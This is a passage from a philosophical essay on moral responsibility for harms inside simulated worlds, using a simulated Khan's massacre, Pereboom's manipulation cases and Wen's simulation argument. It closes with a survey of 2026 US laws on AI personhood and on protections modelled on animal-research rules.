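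The operator may be doing more than allowing the massacre. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and doesn't brake has killed him, not merely let him die, because the driver set the car in motion. The operator likewise set the simulated world in motion. Suppose also that one version of the software runs until the operator presses "stop", while another halts after every simulated hour until the operator presses "continue". An operator who sees the Khan ride out and presses "continue" seems to be doing something, while one who doesn't press "stop" seems to be allowing something. Yet it would be strange if the operator's guilt depended on which version of the software was running.

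One point in the operator's favor is that the computer carries out the villagers' attempts to escape just as it carries out the Khan's sword strokes, and it sustains everyone in the simulated world alike. In that respect, the operator is less like the driver than like someone who supplies electricity to a whole city, including its murderers.

Suppose the operator only allows the deaths. Allowing harm is still very bad when preventing it is easy and is one's job. A babysitter who watches a toddler drown in the bath can't defend herself by saying that she never touched him. The operator has special duties to the villagers because they depend on the operator completely, and could have saved them by pressing a button.

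The Khan's guilt doesn't reduce the operator's either. If wolves attacked the villagers instead, nobody inside the simulation would be to blame, but the villagers would be in just as much danger and the operator could save them just as easily. If the operator ought to have stopped the wolves, the operator ought to have stopped the Khan. Blame is not a fixed amount divided among the guilty. If a guard leaves a cell open knowing that the prisoner means to kill someone, and the prisoner does, a court has no reason to shorten either one's sentence because the other is also guilty.

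Human violence, unlike an attack by wolves, raises the question of respect for the inhabitants' own choices. An operator who prevented every quarrel and unkind word would be controlling their lives. That is a good reason to allow small wrongs but a poor reason to allow a massacre, because police don't disrespect anyone's freedom when they stop a murderer, and the victims lose all of their freedom if nobody intervenes.

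The Khan is a moral patient as well as a moral agent, which limits what the operator may do to stop him. If the operator could pause the world and put a flooded river across his road, deleting him would be an unnecessary killing.

### Whether the Khan can blame his makers

The Khan has a defence too. He did not choose the rule, the steppe or his own temper, and other people chose at least some of them. Philosophers examine such defences with stories about manipulation. In a well-known series by Derk Pereboom, a man called Plum kills someone called White. In the first story, scientists control Plum's brain directly. In the second, they have programmed him in advance to reason in a way that leads to murder. In the third, his family and community have rigorously trained him to reason that way. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a universe with deterministic laws. Most people excuse him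 in the first story. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any story and the next, and concludes that in a deterministic universe nobody is morally responsible for anything.

Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, brings simulated people into this debate. Wen argues that simulating people and manipulating them have the same structure: one party sets up an initial state, fixed laws carry it forward, and another party then does what the state and the laws together make inevitable. Applied to the Khan, the comparison looks like this:

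| | Someone sets things up | Laws carry them forward | Someone else acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Scientists program Plum | The laws of nature | Plum kills White |
| Simulation | The builder chooses a grid | The rule of Life | The Khan kills the villagers |

Wen reasons that if the two cases have the same structure, any reason to excuse Plum or hold him responsible also applies to the Khan. Pereboom's allies would excuse both, but Wen holds both responsible, for two reasons.

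One argument concerns what simulators want. Wen thinks people find more meaning in life if they can deserve credit for what they do, and that people with meaningful lives put in more effort. For example, someone trying to cure cancer will work harder if the praise would be for her own achievement. Simulations are expensive, so even a malevolent simulator would want inhabitants who are responsible for their acts. But this shows only that a simulator has a reason to want responsible inhabitants, not that it would succeed in creating them. Inhabitants who falsely believed they deserved credit would also work just as hard.

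Wen's other reason is that a simulated world can have everything around a person that we look for when we hold someone responsible: agents, actions, and a society whose members resent and appreciate one another. The villagers curse the Khan but not the weather. Wen accepts that these are strong signs of responsibility but don't guarantee it. Pereboom could answer that the villagers are making the same mistake as White's grieving friends.

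The full argument also includes the premise that we ourselves live in a simulation, which Wen assumes for the sake of argument. The comparison is useful without that premise, because it turns the Khan's plea into a familiar one. It also helps to separate three ways in which the massacre might have come about:

- The builder sets up a steppe with rival clans, and the Khan grows up there.
- The builder tries a million starting grids, picks one in which a Khan kills the people of one particular village, and runs it.
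- The operator changes cells in the Khan's brain as he lowers his sword, and his arm comes down against his will.

In the last case the operator, not the Khan, is the killer, because the Khan's own reasoning does not produce the blow. The other two cases could start from identical grids, and the Khan would then hesitate, deliberate and decide in exactly the same way in both. It is hard to see how the builder's motives could make the Khan guilty in one and innocent in the other. Those motives do make a great difference to the builder's own responsibility, because in the second case the builder used the Khan to commit murder. This leaves aside whatever happened to the people in the other 999,999 grids.

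Suppose instead that the operator edits a gentle man overnight so that he wakes up as a Khan. He reasons well from his new desires, but he did nothing to acquire them. Wen mentions philosophers who think manipulation excuses people when it bypasses their control over their own minds. They could excuse the edited man and still blame the Khan who grew up on the steppe, whose character developed through his own choices. This distinction seems to fit most people's judgements better than treating all manipulation alike. It makes the Khan of the exhibition as responsible as an ordinary murderer in a deterministic universe. Anyone who follows Pereboom and excuses him has to excuse the operator too, if our own laws of nature are deterministic.

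### The plea that mathematics fixed the outcome

The operator might try a grander version of the Khan's defence, and say that Friday's massacre followed mathematically from the starting grid. But, as with the woman's burn, mathematics fixes only what happens if somebody runs the program and changes no cells. If the operator had flooded the road on Thursday night, the same rule would have produced a Friday without a massacre. (Someone who accepts Müller's theory, on which running a closed simulation adds almost nothing, has a different defence, and it is only as good as the theory. It would not cover this world in any case, because the visitor's interference means that it isn't closed.)

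Anyone who makes this plea also confuses a fixed outcome with a known one. An operator who could not have known the outcome is excused by ignorance, not by the outcome being fixed. Suppose the operator had already run the same week once, with the visitor in it, and started it again knowing exactly who would die. The outcome would be just as fixed as before, but the operator would be far more to blame, because they could no longer claim to have hoped that the Khan would turn back.

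### Inhabitants and the law in 2026

If the exhibition were in the United States, a prosecutor could not charge the operator with murdering the villagers, because murder laws protect human beings. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, which are beings or bodies with their own rights and duties. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that Idaho and Utah refuse to treat AI as a person but have adopted laws declaring that embryos are people, and asks how legislators justify the difference. Destroying a world on somebody else's computer might count as property damage, but the victim would be the computer's owner. Prosecutions in other countries would probably fail too, since laws against violence generally protect human beings and laws against cruelty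 protect animals.

Several US states have tried to settle in advance whether AI can be a legal person. AI Frontiers counts bills on the question in 12 states since 2022, of which Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Of these four laws, only Idaho's and Utah's forbid AI personhood, although AI Frontiers describes them all as bans. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) explains that North Dakota's legislators took the prohibition out of their bill and only defined "person" for use in the state's code. Tennessee's law, from April 2026, also defines "person" for the state's code, and excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

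Utah's law is the most thorough. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), no governmental entity may grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, inanimate objects, land, weather, plants, nonhuman animals or several other things. Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2026) defines governmental entities to include courts and the legislature, and a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. A lawyer might argue that the woman in the grid is not an artificial intelligence if somebody copied her from a living brain, since nobody designed the way she thinks. But the computer she runs on is an inanimate object and she has no human body, so a court would have very little scope to recognise her as a legal person.

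The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has sued to overturn the law, which its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls vague and unconstitutional. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in June 2026 and that none of these state laws and bills has an expiry date or any procedure for reviewing the science.

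*can ai be conscious in ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists legislators' motives as religious belief, child safety and the wish to keep human beings accountable for harm. The last is reasonable, because a company might otherwise blame its software. California has addressed this concern without ruling on what AI is. Under a section of the state's civil code that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

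If a court counted the Khan as an AI, and he escaped the simulation and emptied a Californian's bank account, the operator could not avoid liability by blaming him. This rule would not help the villagers, because they can't be plaintiffs. But a state could protect them and still hold the operator responsible, just as we protect children without letting their parents blame everything on them.

The law could protect simulated people without making them legal persons. Liebman lists corporations, ships and municipalities among current legal persons, though none of them can suffer. Dogs are not legal persons, but many jurisdictions imprison people for abusing them, as Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note. Cruelty laws impose duties on humans without changing the victim's legal status. A legislature could write a similar law for simulated people, perhaps even in Utah, which bars legal personhood for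 AI.

Bills that declare AI incapable of feeling are a bigger obstacle to a law against cruelty to AI than bans on personhood, because it is hard to punish cruelty to a being that legally can't feel. The Regulatory Review describes a bill in Ohio that denies that AI is conscious and one in Missouri that declares it non-sentient for all purposes of state law. These bills might also discourage research into whether AI can feel. The Regulatory Review compares them to a 1996 measure in which the US Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. Congress had not banned research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96 per cent.

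### Animal research as a model

Rules for animal research avoid some of these difficulties. In the United States, committees at research institutions regulate the treatment of all vertebrates. The rules limit what researchers may do without requiring anyone to decide whether an animal is a person. The list of protected animals can also grow with the evidence. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel describe how the United Kingdom extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and their relatives after a report found scientific evidence that they feel pain. According to The Regulatory Review, a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. A similar committee could advise on simulations and revise its advice without waiting for a new statute.

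A list of species would not work for programs, though. A simulated mouse is not biologically a vertebrate, and a program that predicts customers' grief belongs to no species. The rules would have to apply to features of the program, such as how closely it follows a brain's organisation, and theories of consciousness differ on which features matter. Matching the protection of living animals would also leave gaps. Flies are not vertebrates, so a committee that does not protect real flies would not protect simulated ones either.

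The committees also need to know where the research takes place. A laboratory with a thousand monkeys is hard to hide, but anyone with enough computing power could simulate an inhabited world in private, and a company that created people while making predictions might not think of itself as doing research. Requiring licences for very large computations might catch some of these cases. Rules for animal research would also give the woman in the grid too little protection, because she needs the right to refuse that human volunteers have.

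Legislators who leave such gaps, and voters who put up with them, may also bear some responsibility. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people who knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm their society's artificial beings share responsibility for that harm. Few people could be guilty of this now, because there are no simulated villagers to protect and most voters have never had reason to think about them. A legislature that had good evidence of a massacre but kept a law under which nobody could stop it would be in much the same position as the company that received the recording on Wednesday.
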